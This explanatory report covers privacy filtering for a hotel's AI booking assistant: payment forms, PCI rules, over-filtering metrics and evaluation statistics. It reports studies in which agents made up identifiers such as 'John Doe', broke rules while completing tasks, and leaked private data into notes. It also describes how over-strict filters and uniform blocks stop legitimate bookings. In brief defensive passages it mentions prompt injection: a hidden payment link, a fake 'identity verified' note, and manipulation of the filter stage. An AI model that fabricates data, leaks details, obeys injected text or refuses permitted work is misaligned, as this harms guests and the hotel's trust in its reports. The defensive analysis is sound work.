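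A hotel probably shouldn't wait for one scheme to become the standard. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects several to survive, each handling a different part of a purchase. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are working to make their schemes compatible. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others are developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses. An ordinary hosted payment form is a sensible first step because it works for both people and agents that can fill in a web page.

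### What the interruption costs

Every secure channel adds a step for the guest, and some guests will give up. The specifications for agent payments contain no figures on how many, so the hotel would have to measure this. Suppose 100 guests a month each owe $60 for a change. If 95 would pay by typing a card number into the chat but only 85 would pay through the form, the form costs the hotel up to $600 a month. That may be less than the cost of securing the chat server, the filter and the model provider for card data. If the hotel already masks card numbers without offering a form, nobody can pay through the assistant, so even a form that many guests abandon is an improvement.

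The hotel can reduce the losses by settling everything else before the form appears, so that payment is the only step left. Frequent guests could save a card with the processor and approve later charges without retyping the number.

A guest who follows a payment link may also come back hours later, when the assistant no longer has access to the conversation. If the filter keeps its table of placeholders for only an hour, [REF_1] will no longer map to Brandt's booking when she pays that evening. The hotel should save the pending change in the booking system, with the real reference, the new dates and the payment session's number. When the processor reports the payment, ordinary software can complete the change and email her a confirmation, even if she has closed the chat. The payment session should expire no later than the hold on the room.

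Each channel can be hard for some disabled guests to use. A blind guest's screen reader may not announce that a form has appeared inside the chat. A guest with a tremor may need more time to type sixteen digits than the session allows, and a deaf guest can't follow spoken instructions for keypad entry. The hotel should label the form properly, let guests extend the time limit and test the form with people who use assistive technology. It should also let guests switch channels without losing the room or starting again.

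The hotel also creates a new risk if it teaches guests to trust payment links. A criminal who knows that the hotel texts links to guests can send Brandt a similar one, and details from a stolen booking would make it convincing. The hotel should therefore use an embedded form instead of a link inside its own website or app. When it has to send a link, it should also show the amount due in the guest's account, so that she can ignore the message and go to the hotel's website herself to pay.

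The assistant itself could also deliver a fraudulent link if an attacker hid one in text the model reads. The model should never write payment links. The payment tool should create them, and the chat software should remove any other payment link before the guest can click on it.

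## Measuring the cost of over-filtering

Suppose 150 guests use the hotel's chat to change bookings in a day. Each must give a booking reference, and 50 of them, like Ms Brandt, also owe money and type in a card number. A filter that removes those 50 card numbers and nothing else has 100% precision and 100% recall, but it stops every payment. Both scores measure how well the filter recognises card numbers, so neither drops when the payment system fails to receive one.

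Scores that check for over-filtering can also miss it. The résumé test by Yashwant and colleagues counted surviving business terms, not identifiers that a transaction needs. Brynjólfsson and colleagues' R-Score rates a redacted text without testing whether it can still be used for a task. In an example from Salesforce's training material, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app. The filter correctly recognises "Amazon" as a company name and masks it, so the model can't tell which app the user means.

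### Suppression rate and completion loss

The suppression rate for needed identifiers measures what the filter withholds from the systems that do the work:

suppression rate = (needed identifiers that the filter stops from reaching the component that needs them) ÷ (all needed identifiers)

Completion loss measures what this does to guests:

completion loss = (share of tasks completed correctly with the filter off) − (share completed correctly with it on)

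The table applies both measures to the 150 guests. In the right-hand column, the hotel has added a payment form and uses the less precise filter from the earlier example, which flagged 60 strings, 48 of them correctly. All 50 guests still type their card numbers into the chat before they use the form.

| | Payment in the chat, precise filter | Payment by form, less precise filter |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter removes | 50 card numbers | 48 card numbers, 9 booking references, 3 loyalty numbers |
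| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Needed identifiers suppressed | 50 of 200 (25%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Completion loss, if every task would otherwise succeed | 33 points | 6 points |

The less precise filter does much less harm because the payment system gets the card numbers from the form. The suppression rate therefore has to depend on whether each value reaches the component that needs it. A booking reference that the model receives only as [REF_1] counts as delivered if the filter restores it before the search. If the hotel can find a booking by either reference or email address, the two count as one need, which is met if either arrives.

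The suppression rate and the completion loss can differ. If a filter stops 5% of needed identifiers at random and a task needs three of them, 14% of tasks lose at least one (1 − 0.95³). But some guests recover by signing in or giving another detail, so a suppressed identifier doesn't always cause a task to fail.

Completion loss also depends on which tasks researchers choose. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, tested a filter that is meant to show phone agents only what the current task needs. On 28 tasks they built to measure leaks, agents with the filter completed 92.9%. On 116 ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed 77 without the filter and 64 with it, a completion loss of 11.2 points. A hotel that tested its filter only on conversations written to contain secrets could easily miss a loss of that size.

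### Replaying the same tasks

The hotel can measure completion loss before it affects any guest by building a set of test tasks, say 300, from the kinds of request it really gets. It fills a copy of its booking system with invented guests whose identifiers have the same formats as real ones. The references have ten digits, and the card numbers pass the Luhn check but belong to nobody. Some guests should share a surname, so that the tests can show whether the assistant confuses them. The standard retail data that Zhao and colleagues used for their same-name experiment has 500 customers, and no two had the same name and zip code until they added some who did, so the original data could not have revealed that mistake.

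Each task needs a correct final state, such as Brandt's booking moved by a week and $60 charged once. A script compares the booking system with that state at the end of the conversation. For some tasks the right ending is a refusal or a transfer to an employee. Agyemang and colleagues used a judge model to choose the better answer, which is useful for advice and summaries but doesn't show whether the assistant moved the booking.

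The hotel should rerun tasks rather than replay old transcripts. Once the filter changes a message, the assistant replies differently, and the guest's saved answer no longer fits. *GUIGuard-Bench* replayed recorded screenshots, which made it easy to compare an agent's plans with and without masking, but it warns that this method can't directly measure completed tasks. A language model can play the guest, given a goal and a set of details. It should see its own messages unfiltered, as the simulated customers in the study by Bao and colleagues did, because a real guest also sees her messages as she typed them.

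The hotel then runs every task under three conditions: with the filter off, with the filter on, and with the filter on and given an answer key. The key lists the kinds of identifier that each component needs for that task, but the filter still uses its own detector to classify identifiers. If the detector correctly recognises a booking reference and the key lists booking references for the booking system, the filter lets the reference through. If the detector misclassifies the reference as a phone number, the filter still removes it, because the key doesn't list phone numbers. The results below are invented.

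| Condition | Tasks completed, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Filter off | 240 (80%) |
| Filter on | 201 (67%) |
| Filter on, with the answer key | 225 (75%) |

The completion loss is 13 points. Correcting the policy with the answer key recovers eight of them, which were lost to policy errors that the hotel can fix by changing its rules. The other five come mainly from detection errors, which require a better detector or a list of the hotel's own reference formats. A task with both kinds of error counts under detection because it still fails after the policy is corrected. The five points can also include tasks in which the labels confused the model. To separate these, the hotel can add a run in which software removes exactly the unneeded identifiers, since the hotel invented them and knows where they are.

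This only works if the answer key is right. In *GUIGuard-Bench*, ten people labeled the same sample of screenshots. Their agreement on what was private and how to classify it, including whether the task needed it, was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hotel can avoid much of this disagreement with the deletion test described earlier. In the benchmark's online test, masking software without an answer key tried to let the needed information through, but agents still completed far fewer tasks than with no masking. That result reflects both wrong guesses about what the task needed and failures to find the information at all.

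Another technique is to fork a conversation when the filter removes something and continue one copy with the value restored. Bao and colleagues did this at 150 points where masking appeared to have removed a detail the task needed. Restoring the customer's original reply raised success by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a check of the labels. For the hotel, a fork would show how much a single removal lowers success and how much of that loss the assistant's follow-up question recovers.

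### How many tasks and how many runs

A language model may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, and 300 tasks are only a sample of what guests ask for. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between runs of the same task

Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, but only adding tasks reduces the uncertainty caused by testing a sample of tasks.

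Comparing results task by task helps as well, because a hard task tends to be hard with or without the filter. Suppose that, in the invented results above, 45 tasks succeeded only with the filter off and 6 succeeded only with it on. With b = 45, c = 6 and n = 300 tasks, the standard error of the completion loss is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the completion loss extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 8.6 to 17.4 points. If the hotel ignored the pairs and treated the two runs as separate groups of tasks, the interval would be 6 to 20 points.

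Wang gives an example from a coding test with 164 questions. If two models each answer about half of them correctly, an unpaired comparison can distinguish a difference from chance only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over several runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Many companies could afford the extra runs more easily than another thousand good test tasks.

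But repeated runs of one task are not separate pieces of evidence. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed 495 runs of coding problems, five for each problem. Runs of the same problem tended to agree, with a typical correlation of 0.744. With R runs per problem and correlation ρ, an interval that treats all the runs as independent is too narrow by a factor of about

√(1 + (R − 1)ρ) = √(1 + 4 × 0.744) ≈ 2

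The measured factor was 2.05. With the wider intervals and paired comparisons, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. If the hotel's tasks behaved similarly, 1,500 runs across 300 tasks would give only as much information as about 377 independent runs.

A two-level bootstrap handles this. Software draws 300 tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then draws runs at random within each chosen task and recalculates the completion loss. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It must keep each task's filter-on and filter-off results together, or the benefit of pairing disappears.

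Yuan and Li provide a good model for reporting the results. When they replaced erased values with placeholders on 138 phone tasks, the Qwen agent completed 20 tasks it had previously failed, failed 11 it had previously completed, and had the same result on the other 107. Its success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.45 to +14.49. The Gemini agent gained 11 tasks and lost 7, a rise of 2.9 points, with an interval from −2.90 to +8.70. The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

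Totals alone leave much more room for doubt. The 13-task drop in the test by Shen and colleagues would be clear evidence of harm if the filter made 13 tasks fail and fixed none, since the interval for the drop would be about 5.5 to 17 points. If it made 30 fail and fixed 17, the interval would include zero.

The hotel should also run the filter-off condition twice, to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Bao and colleagues did this while training an agent on booking tasks. The two runs differed by 0.1 points, compared with losses of 4.9 points under light masking and 9.9 points under heavy masking.

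Measuring rare errors takes far more tasks than measuring common ones. If the assistant never changes the wrong guest's booking in 300 tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 40 wrongly changed bookings in 4,000 conversations. The hotel can write extra tasks with same-name guests to look for this error, but it can't use those tasks to estimate how often the error happens in ordinary traffic.

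### The Verifier Tax

Completion loss counts all completed tasks as equally good. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can mislead. The paper studies safety checks on an agent's actions, but its method also applies to privacy filters. In the most protected design, a language model examined each action before it ran and could reject it with a reason, and the agent could then try again. After three rejections in a turn, the software let the last attempt through.

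They used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from tau-bench, the test family that Zhao and colleagues also used. Two fairly small models ran every task three times in each of three designs, which made 2,970 conversations. The researchers then split the completed tasks in two:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

A success is unsafe if the agent broke a rule on the way, for example by changing an account before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's agreement, or using an identifier it had made up. The table compares the agent without a checker to the design whose checker had the company's rules. The last column gives the amount of text the agent's models read and wrote.

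| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, with checker | Text processed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as much |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as much |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as much |
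| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as much |

The checker hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. The largest loss was 3.4 points, which is within the noise. But it used more computing and improved safety very little. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the checker was harmless and missed that most of the successes broke a rule.

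In the retail tasks, a checker rejected 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. Sah and colleagues conclude that the checkers spot violations well but the agents can't find a permitted way to finish afterwards. However, the agents failed at most tasks even without a rejection. Conversations in which the checker rejected something, with no other error, succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with no rejection or error. A low success rate after a rejection therefore doesn't mean that the rejection caused the failure. Harder tasks probably also lead to more rejections. Forking the conversations would have shown whether the rejections caused the failures or the agents would have failed anyway.

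In one of their cases, a retail customer hesitated to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The test system accepted this, and the task counted as completed. A filter that removes a guest's name and reference also leaves the agent with nothing to enter in a required field. The hotel's replay should therefore count every identifier that appears in a tool call but came from neither the guest nor the hotel's systems.

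Sah and colleagues propose to block made-up identifiers with software that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call has retrieved. Taken literally, this rule would create a new kind of over-filtering. Brandt types her reference, so no tool has returned it when the assistant first needs it. The software would have to accept identifiers from the guest's messages too. Their definition of a made-up identifier has a similar problem, which may help explain why their audit reported made-up identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations.

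For a privacy filter, the hotel should likewise report the share of tasks completed without a leak separately from the share completed with one. If the assistant moves Brandt's booking but writes her card number into a log, the task is an unsafe success. Moon and colleagues merge task accuracy and privacy into one average, which is useful for ranking models but doesn't let a company weigh a lost booking against a leaked card number.

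### Measuring a live assistant

Tests with simulated guests don't measure how often over-filtering annoys real guests or leads them to phone the front desk. Once the filter is running, the hotel can look for signs of these problems in its own records.

| Event after a removal | How to count it | What can distort the count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request | The assistant asks for the same kind of identifier again | Guests also mistype references |
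| Transfer | An employee takes over the chat | Some requests always need an employee |
| Abandonment | The guest leaves with the request unfinished | Some guests finish by phone |
| Wrong-account action | Staff later reverse a change to another guest's booking | Nobody may notice for weeks |
| Less protected resend | The guest sends the value as a photo, in words or by ordinary email | The filter misses many of these |

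Repeated requests are the earliest sign of a bad change to the filter, usually appearing within minutes. Actions on the wrong account are much rarer but do more harm. For these, the hotel should record whether the assistant warned the guest that the account might be the wrong one, as Zhao and colleagues did, because a mistake made without a warning is harder for anyone to catch.

Resending can reverse the filter's benefit. If the filter removes Brandt's card number and she sends a photo of the card instead, the hotel's image store holds her name, card number and expiry date, and perhaps her security code. The filter doesn't recognise these attempts, so the hotel can't count them from the filter's log. An employee would have to estimate their number by reading a sample of the conversations in which the filter removed something.

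A measured success rate can also leave out guests who abandon their requests. Suppose 1,000 guests start a request and the filter drives 120 of them away. Of the 880 who stay, 800 succeed. The hotel then installs a stricter filter, which drives away 270 of the next 1,000 guests, and 690 of the remaining 730 succeed. The success rate has risen from 91% to 95% among guests who stayed, but fallen from 80% to 69% among all who started. A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat has the same flaw, since it reaches only guests who stay to the end. After a few months, regular guests may stop using the chat, so the hotel should also track how many people start a chat and how many phone instead.

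The filter can hide its own effects in another way. If the transcript shows only [PHONE] where Brandt typed her reference, an analyst can't check whether she changed the booking by phone the next day. The hotel could calculate a keyed hash of the reference before the filter removes it, then compare that hash with hashes of the references for bookings that staff changed that week. The analyst would learn whether there was a match without seeing the reference.

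The hotel can test a new filter more safely on identifiers it already lets through by running the filter in a detect-only mode, such as the one in Amazon Bedrock. It can record what the filter would have removed, then check which of those values the booking system used in a successful lookup. This gives a fair estimate of the suppression rate without breaking any requests. The method isn't suitable for card numbers that should never reach the model.

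Little field data of this kind is public. The most informative case is Salesforce's decision to turn masking off for its agents, but the company gave no figures for accuracy, delay or failed tasks. In other products, Salesforce logs what its masking does and gives customers dashboards to review it. Customers can see from such a log how often the software masked a phone number, but not how often it mistook an order number that somebody needed for a phone number. The published measurements of completion loss come from tests with simulated customers or phone apps, so a hotel has no industry average for comparison and has to measure its own loss.

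### What 600 lost identifiers cost

All the figures in this example are invented. In one month, 4,000 conversations need an identifier, and the filter removes it in 600 of them.

| What happens next | Conversations | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee takes over | 360 | $8 | $2,880 |
| The guest gives up | 240 | $40 | $9,600 |
| All | 600 | | $12,480 |

The filter costs the hotel $12,480 a month. That is $3.12 for each of the 4,000 conversations that needed an identifier, or $20.80 for each of the 600 that lost one. If every conversation needed exactly one identifier, the suppression rate is 15%. If the assistant would otherwise have completed all these tasks, the completion loss is 15 points, or 6 points if the hotel counts requests that employees finish as completed.

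More than three-quarters of the cost comes from guests who give up, and this part is the hardest to measure. The $40 should be the profit the hotel loses, not the price of the room. If half of the 240 guests phone instead and each call costs $8, the monthly total falls to $8,640, or $2.16 per conversation. The hotel should also subtract guests who would have left without any filter. Randomly assigning guests to two versions of the filter would show how many leave because of the stricter one.

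### When suppression is worth it

The hotel can now compare the cost of removing an identifier with the cost of letting it through. Let p be the extra chance that someone misuses the value if the filter lets it through, and E the loss if that happens. Let f be the chance that removing the value makes the task fail, and T the cost of that failure. The expected losses are then

letting the value through: p × E

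suppressing it: f × T

On these terms, the filter should suppress the value only if p × E is greater than f × T.

In the example, losing a needed identifier costs $20.80 on average. If misuse of a stolen booking reference costs $500, removing references from the chat makes sense only if more than 4.2% of the references let through would be misused. A rate that high is very unlikely for references sent to a model provider under a proper contract. But removing references from a log that nobody needs to search breaks no task, so f is close to zero and even a tiny risk justifies the removal. The hotel therefore has to apply the rule separately to each component.

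The comparison should also include the cost of a safer route, such as a placeholder or a payment form. That cost includes the work of running it, the guests it puts off and any remaining risk. If a placeholder for the booking reference costs a few cents per conversation, it is far cheaper than a $20.80 failure and may also be a better choice than sending the real value.

The rule is less reliable for rare, very large losses. Suppose the hotel takes 12,000 card payments a year through its assistant, and having card numbers in the transcripts adds a 1% chance per year of a $3 million breach. The payment form deters some guests, which costs the hotel an average of $6 per payment, based on the earlier example's maximum of $600 per 100 guests.

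| Option | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Let card numbers into the chat and transcripts | $30,000 |
| Remove them and offer no other way to pay | $249,600 |
| Use a payment form | $72,000 |

The rule correctly excludes removing the numbers without an alternative, but it also favors leaving them in the transcripts. That result depends on the 1% chance of a breach, which the hotel has no good way to estimate. If the chance were 2.5%, the form would be cheaper. Ten years without a breach wouldn't be enough to estimate it, since a hotel with a 25% yearly chance would still have about a 6% chance of going that long without one. The table also leaves out the cost of securing the chat for card data, which alone could make the form cheaper.

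An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A hotel with $1 million in reserves would not survive a $3 million loss, and saving $42,000 in an ordinary year would do little to make up for that risk. The hotel should start by ruling out any option with more than a very small chance of a loss it could not absorb, along with anything that is prohibited outright, such as keeping a security code after authorisation, however many bookings that would help complete. It should then compare the expected costs of the remaining options.

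The result also depends on whose losses the hotel counts. Suppose that removing Mr Osei's passport number from a screen costs the hotel an average of 50 cents in extra work, and that leaving it there creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse, which would cost the hotel $100 and Mr Osei $2,000. If the hotel counts only its own losses, the expected loss from misuse is 10 cents, which is less than the cost of the extra work, so it leaves the number visible. If it also counts Mr Osei's losses, the expected loss is $2.10, and it should remove the number.

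The same omission can also lead to too much filtering. If Brandt can't change her booking, she may lose $150 on a room she won't use, while the hotel keeps the money. The hotel's accounts might even show the failed request as a gain. To use the rule fairly, the hotel has to include the guest's losses in both E and T. Even then, the totals can hide that one person takes the risk and another gets the benefit. For example, Osei's passport number may be exposed so that Brandt can finish the registration faster. Sending him his own form would let him decide whether to take that risk.

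## Designing an assistant under payment-card rules

The hotel can let Ms Brandt change her booking and pay for it without her card number passing through the chat. It must first decide which systems each identifier will pass through, before any guest starts typing. The design below is for a text chat on the hotel's website, with a model run by an outside provider and a hosted form supplied by a payment company.

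### The six identifiers

| Identifier | Who needs the value | In what form | Method | What the hotel keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Booking search | Exact | Tokenization | The booking record |
| Booking reference | Booking search and booking change | All ten digits | Tokenization | The booking record and a protected field beside the transcript |
| Email address | Email program | Exact | Tokenization | The booking record |
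| Card number | Payment company | Full number | Secure channel, with masking if a guest types it into the chat | The last four digits, and a payment token if the hotel may charge the card again |
| Security code | Payment company, for one authorisation | Full code | Secure channel, with masking if a guest types it into the chat | Nothing |
| Passport number | Registration system | Full number | Secure channel, with masking if a guest types it into the chat | The registration record, for as long as the law requires |

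The surname protects against typing mistakes. If Brandt gets one digit of her reference wrong, she may enter another guest's reference, but the search can reject it because the surname doesn't match. The model can work with the placeholder [NAME_1] instead of the surname. Filters often miss names, so the provider will sometimes receive a surname, which does little harm. Once the search has found the booking, the filter can look for the exact surname on the record instead of guessing which words are names. It should make an exception for a guest called May, because it could otherwise remove the month from her arrival date.

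A filter on the hotel's server can avoid mistaking a booking reference for a phone number by checking each ten-digit number against current bookings before labeling it. The hotel should limit failed checks so that nobody can use the chat to search for valid references. The hotel keeps a copy of the reference alongside the transcript because staff will need it if Brandt later disputes the charge.

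The model can request a confirmation email without seeing Brandt's address, which only the email program needs. By default, the confirmation should go to the address already on the booking. If someone gives a new address in the chat, the hotel should first email the old address to verify the change, because otherwise an impostor who knew the booking reference could redirect Brandt's emails.

None of the hotel's own systems needs the card number or security code, so both go through the payment form. The assistant shows only the last four digits. Under PCI SSC's standard, assessors check for a documented list of the roles that need to see more of the card number than the issuer's digits and the last four, and in this design that list is empty.

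PCI DSS doesn't cover passport numbers, so the hotel could accept them in the chat and use placeholders. A form is still better, because Mr Osei can enter his own number and passport formats vary so much between countries that a filter would miss many of them.

Blocking doesn't appear in any row of the table. The hotel can reserve it for outgoing text, such as a note to staff that contains a full card number by mistake.

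### When the assistant needs a payment

Suppose the assistant has found Brandt's booking. It writes, "I can move your arrival from 12 to 19 March. The later stay costs $60 more. Would you like to go ahead?" She says yes, and it replies, "Please pay using the form below. It sends your card details straight to our payment company, so please don't type them into the chat. I'm holding the room until 3:40."

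The assistant warns her before she reaches for her card. If it asked "What's your card number?" instead, she would naturally answer in the chat, and the hotel would have to secure the chat for card data.

When the payment company reports success, the assistant writes, "Your $60 payment went through on the Visa ending in 4417, and you now arrive on 19 March." If the bank declines the card, the assistant writes, "Your bank declined the card, so I haven't changed your booking. You can try another card in the form. I'm still holding the room until 3:40." Both messages cover the payment and the booking, because a guest told about only one may guess wrongly about the other.

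### When the guest has already typed a card number

Brandt sent all her details in her first message, including her card number and security code. PCI SSC advises merchants that don't want to secure such a channel to delete unsolicited card details before their systems can store, process or transmit them further. For these merchants, deletion has to happen before the assistant processes the message.

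1. Intercept the message and remove the card details before it reaches the model, the transcript or any log.
2. Delete any other copy, including an unprocessed one that the chat platform keeps.
3. Explain to Brandt what happened.
4. Offer the payment form.
5. Resume the booking change with the rest of her message.

Several products can do the first step. Gladly's *Automatic Redaction of Credit/Debit Card Numbers* describes software that removes the number in the customer's browser after she presses Enter, though it isn't guaranteed to find every number. Zendesk's *Masking card numbers in messages* describes a setting that replaces all but the last four digits when the message arrives, before the software stores or forwards the text. The hotel could use a filter in each place, but the second should work differently from the first, for example by joining digits that a guest sent in separate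 messages. Otherwise, both will miss the same numbers.

For mobile apps, LivePerson offers a "client-only" masking option that hides the text on the customer's device but sends the real value to the server. This is useful when an employee needs the value. But if the hotel used it for card numbers, Brandt would see a masked number and could reasonably think that the hotel had never received the real one.

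The hotel can test deletion by typing an invented card number and security code into its chat, then searching for them. PCI SSC's standard lists places where assessors should look for stored security codes, including debugging and error logs, trace files, databases and the memory files a program saves when it crashes.

A bad reply would be, "Your message was blocked for security reasons. Please provide your card number to continue." It doesn't tell Brandt which part of her message caused the problem or whether the hotel has charged her, and it asks her to send her card number again.

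A good reply would be, "I've removed the card details from your message because I can't take them in the chat. I haven't charged your card. I've found your booking and can move your arrival to 19 March for $60 more. To go ahead, please pay in the form below." Ordinary software should supply the first two sentences as fixed text, and only after the removal has worked. Brandt doesn't have to retype anything, because the filter kept placeholders for her surname, reference and email address and left the new date unchanged.

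### Filtering by task stage

A security code has three or four digits, like many room numbers. The filter needs to remove security codes, but removing every number of that length would damage ordinary requests. The hotel can solve this by changing the filter's rules as the task progresses, though the filter removes full card numbers at every stage.

| Stage | What the tools may receive from the chat | What the filter does at this stage |
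|---|---|---|
| Finding the booking | Surname and reference | Checks ten-digit numbers against current bookings |
| Changing the dates | New dates | Requires a new check before the assistant can use another reference |
| Paying | Nothing | Removes three- and four-digit numbers and refuses photos |
| Confirming | Email address | Releases the address only to the email program |
| After confirmation | Nothing | Checks notes and summaries, then deletes the placeholders |

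If card details arrive before the payment stage, as Brandt's did, the filter applies the payment rules to that message and the next one. It leaves alone any number that the guest clearly describes as something else, such as a room number. Ordinary software should move the task between stages when it receives a result such as "booking found" or "paid". If the model could choose the stage, an attacker who manipulated it could choose the stage with the weakest rules.

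In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested a similar idea by checking each value in a tool call just before the call ran. In their hotel example, an unprotected agent adds a passport number and home address from the guest's profile to a reservation request. Their software checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this tool should receive it. It then sends the value, asks the user about it or removes it.

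The evaluation used 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, with four models. The figures below are averages across the models. A task counts as successful if it would succeed once the user approved everything the software asked about.

| Protection | Unauthorised release, everyday tasks | Unauthorised release, high-risk tasks | Success, everyday tasks | Success, high-risk tasks |
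|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instructions to the model | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| Check on each value | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instructions prevented slightly more leaks than the check did, but they made many tasks fail. When simulated users refused every request for approval, the success rate with the check fell to about 93%, so most tasks didn't depend on the values that needed approval. Real users might misunderstand the requests or tire of them.

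Fu and Fu removed one part of the check at a time, and leaks rose most when they removed the test of whether the tool was a suitable recipient. That supports giving each tool its own permissions. Over-filtering still occurred, however. Of the remaining errors, 43% withheld too much, 39% were unnecessary questions, and 18% released too much.

### What the model receives instead

If the filter removes Brandt's card number without any notice, the assistant may ask for it. The filter should therefore add a note that the guest sent a card number, that software removed it and that the assistant should offer the payment form. ServiceNow similarly uses a system message to notify both the customer and the human agent when it masks sensitive data. The hotel should send the note to the model separately from the guest's text. Otherwise a guest could type a false note, such as "identity verified", and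 the model might treat it as genuine.

Tools should return verdicts where they can, such as "details match", "over 21" or "paid". The hotel's software must also store each verdict with the booking it applies to, so that a guest who has proved that one booking is hers can't use the result to open a stranger's.

Verdicts also help keep card numbers out of saved notes and training data. Some assistants save notes about a customer for her next visit, and companies may train models on old conversations. PCI SSC's AI principles list unsecured account data among the things to keep out of AI datasets. If the assistant saved Brandt's card number in its notes, the hotel would be storing card data somewhere nobody had planned to protect. PCI DSS also requires merchants to verify at least every three months that they have deleted card data they no longer need. The hotel has no reliable way to delete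 one card number from a trained model, as it could from a database.

The assistant's long-term notes should therefore consist of a few permitted fields, such as preferred language and floor, instead of free text. Training data should come only from filtered transcripts that have been scanned again for card numbers. A check on tool calls doesn't replace these measures. Fu and Fu's check, for example, doesn't cover shared memory or the assistant's final replies.

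### After the task succeeds

Once Brandt has paid, the assistant may still write a confirmation, a summary of the chat and a note for the front desk. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, found that agents often leak private facts in this kind of follow-up work. Their benchmark, published in June, has 2,150 cases, of which 1,150 are synthetic business tasks and the rest are adaptations of existing tests. For each case, a table lists which private facts each tool may receive. Nine agents worked with simulated business systems that recorded everything they were sent. The main measure is

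leak rate = (forbidden facts that reached a tool) ÷ (all chances to send a tool a forbidden fact)

If a note to housekeeping should leave out Brandt's email address, reference, payment details and phone number, and the assistant includes two of them, the leak rate for that note is 50%.

On the synthetic tasks, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but their leak rates ranged from 16.5% to 28.6%. The agents with the two highest completion scores had leak rates of about 27%. Leaks were most common in support tickets, at 51.4%, compared with 34.8% in handoffs to other teams. More than 80% of the message, description and work-note fields that agents filled in contained at least one forbidden fact.

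In one case, GPT-5.5 helped a patient through an outpatient visit. It handled the identity check and clinical steps largely as it should, but then put the patient's name, phone number, symptom, department, insurance type and the last digits of a payment card into an administrative summary and a note to another team. It had needed the card digits only for the payment. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in a tax case, where an email and a handoff included income and family details. They also found it in a security case, where the agent replaced an exposed access key and then copied the old key into its report.

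The agents did not receive the table of permissions, so the test measured what they do by default. The permissions were also strict. In the healthcare example, the team that takes over may not receive the patient's name, but a hotel employee who takes over Brandt's chat probably needs her name. Some of the measured leaks would therefore be acceptable in a real business. Travel booking had the lowest leak rate of the 23 kinds of synthetic task, at 12.3%, and the agents still scored 97.6 for completing it.

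The hotel should keep its privacy controls running after the payment succeeds. Software can build most notes from fixed fields. Housekeeping gets the room and the new dates, accounts gets the payment's number and amount, and the front desk gets the surname and booking reference. If the assistant has to add free text, the filter should check it against what its reader is allowed to see. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room belongs in the front desk's note but not in the payment record, and a filter that looks only for card numbers would allow it in both.

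If a note still contains a full card number, the software should block it and send a version made only from the fixed fields, so the front desk still learns the new dates. The hotel's tests should also wait for these notes before counting a task as safely completed.

### The case for a uniform block

All these rules give the hotel more to maintain and get wrong. Six identifiers, five stages and six possible destinations make 180 combinations, and each new destination adds 30. A developer may connect a new tool and forget to set its permissions, or copy a rule from a tool that needed more data. If the assistant refused every message containing an identifier, the hotel would have one rule to test and explain to an assessor.

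The hotel can avoid most of this complexity by withholding identifiers from tools unless a written rule allows them through. It then maintains perhaps a dozen exceptions instead of 180 decisions, and a forgotten permission causes a failed task rather than a leak. The exceptions add little to the PCI DSS assessment because they cover surnames, booking references and email addresses in a chat that isn't meant to hold card data. The design already bars the chat from ever passing on card numbers or security codes, and the assessor can examine that rule without studying how the assistant finds bookings.

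Li and Xu's experiments show that a uniform block can leave an assistant with few usable tool calls. They compared ways of protecting private data in 60 synthetic scenarios. When software blocked every tool call that would send highly sensitive data to an outside company, only 3% of scenarios still had usable calls. When it blocked only health and financial data, 37% did. When it rewrote the calls to remove unneeded details, all the calls remained usable. However, 97% of the scenarios contained highly sensitive data, so a block would disrupt ordinary traffic less.

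Rewriting can also fail. "Usable" meant only that a call had the right format and kept the fields the tool was supposed to need. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests, which failed because the software had removed the addresses. The software also made an unnecessary change in two of 20 harmless scenarios. A company that replaces a block with more selective rules therefore still has to test whether the tasks work.

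A uniform block is still the better choice for an assistant that only answers general questions. It can also suit a small guesthouse. If 20 guests a month want to change a booking and an employee can handle each request for $8, the guesthouse spends $160 a month, which is probably less than maintaining the exceptions would cost. A larger hotel that discovers a leak might switch to a block for a few days while it repairs the faulty rule.

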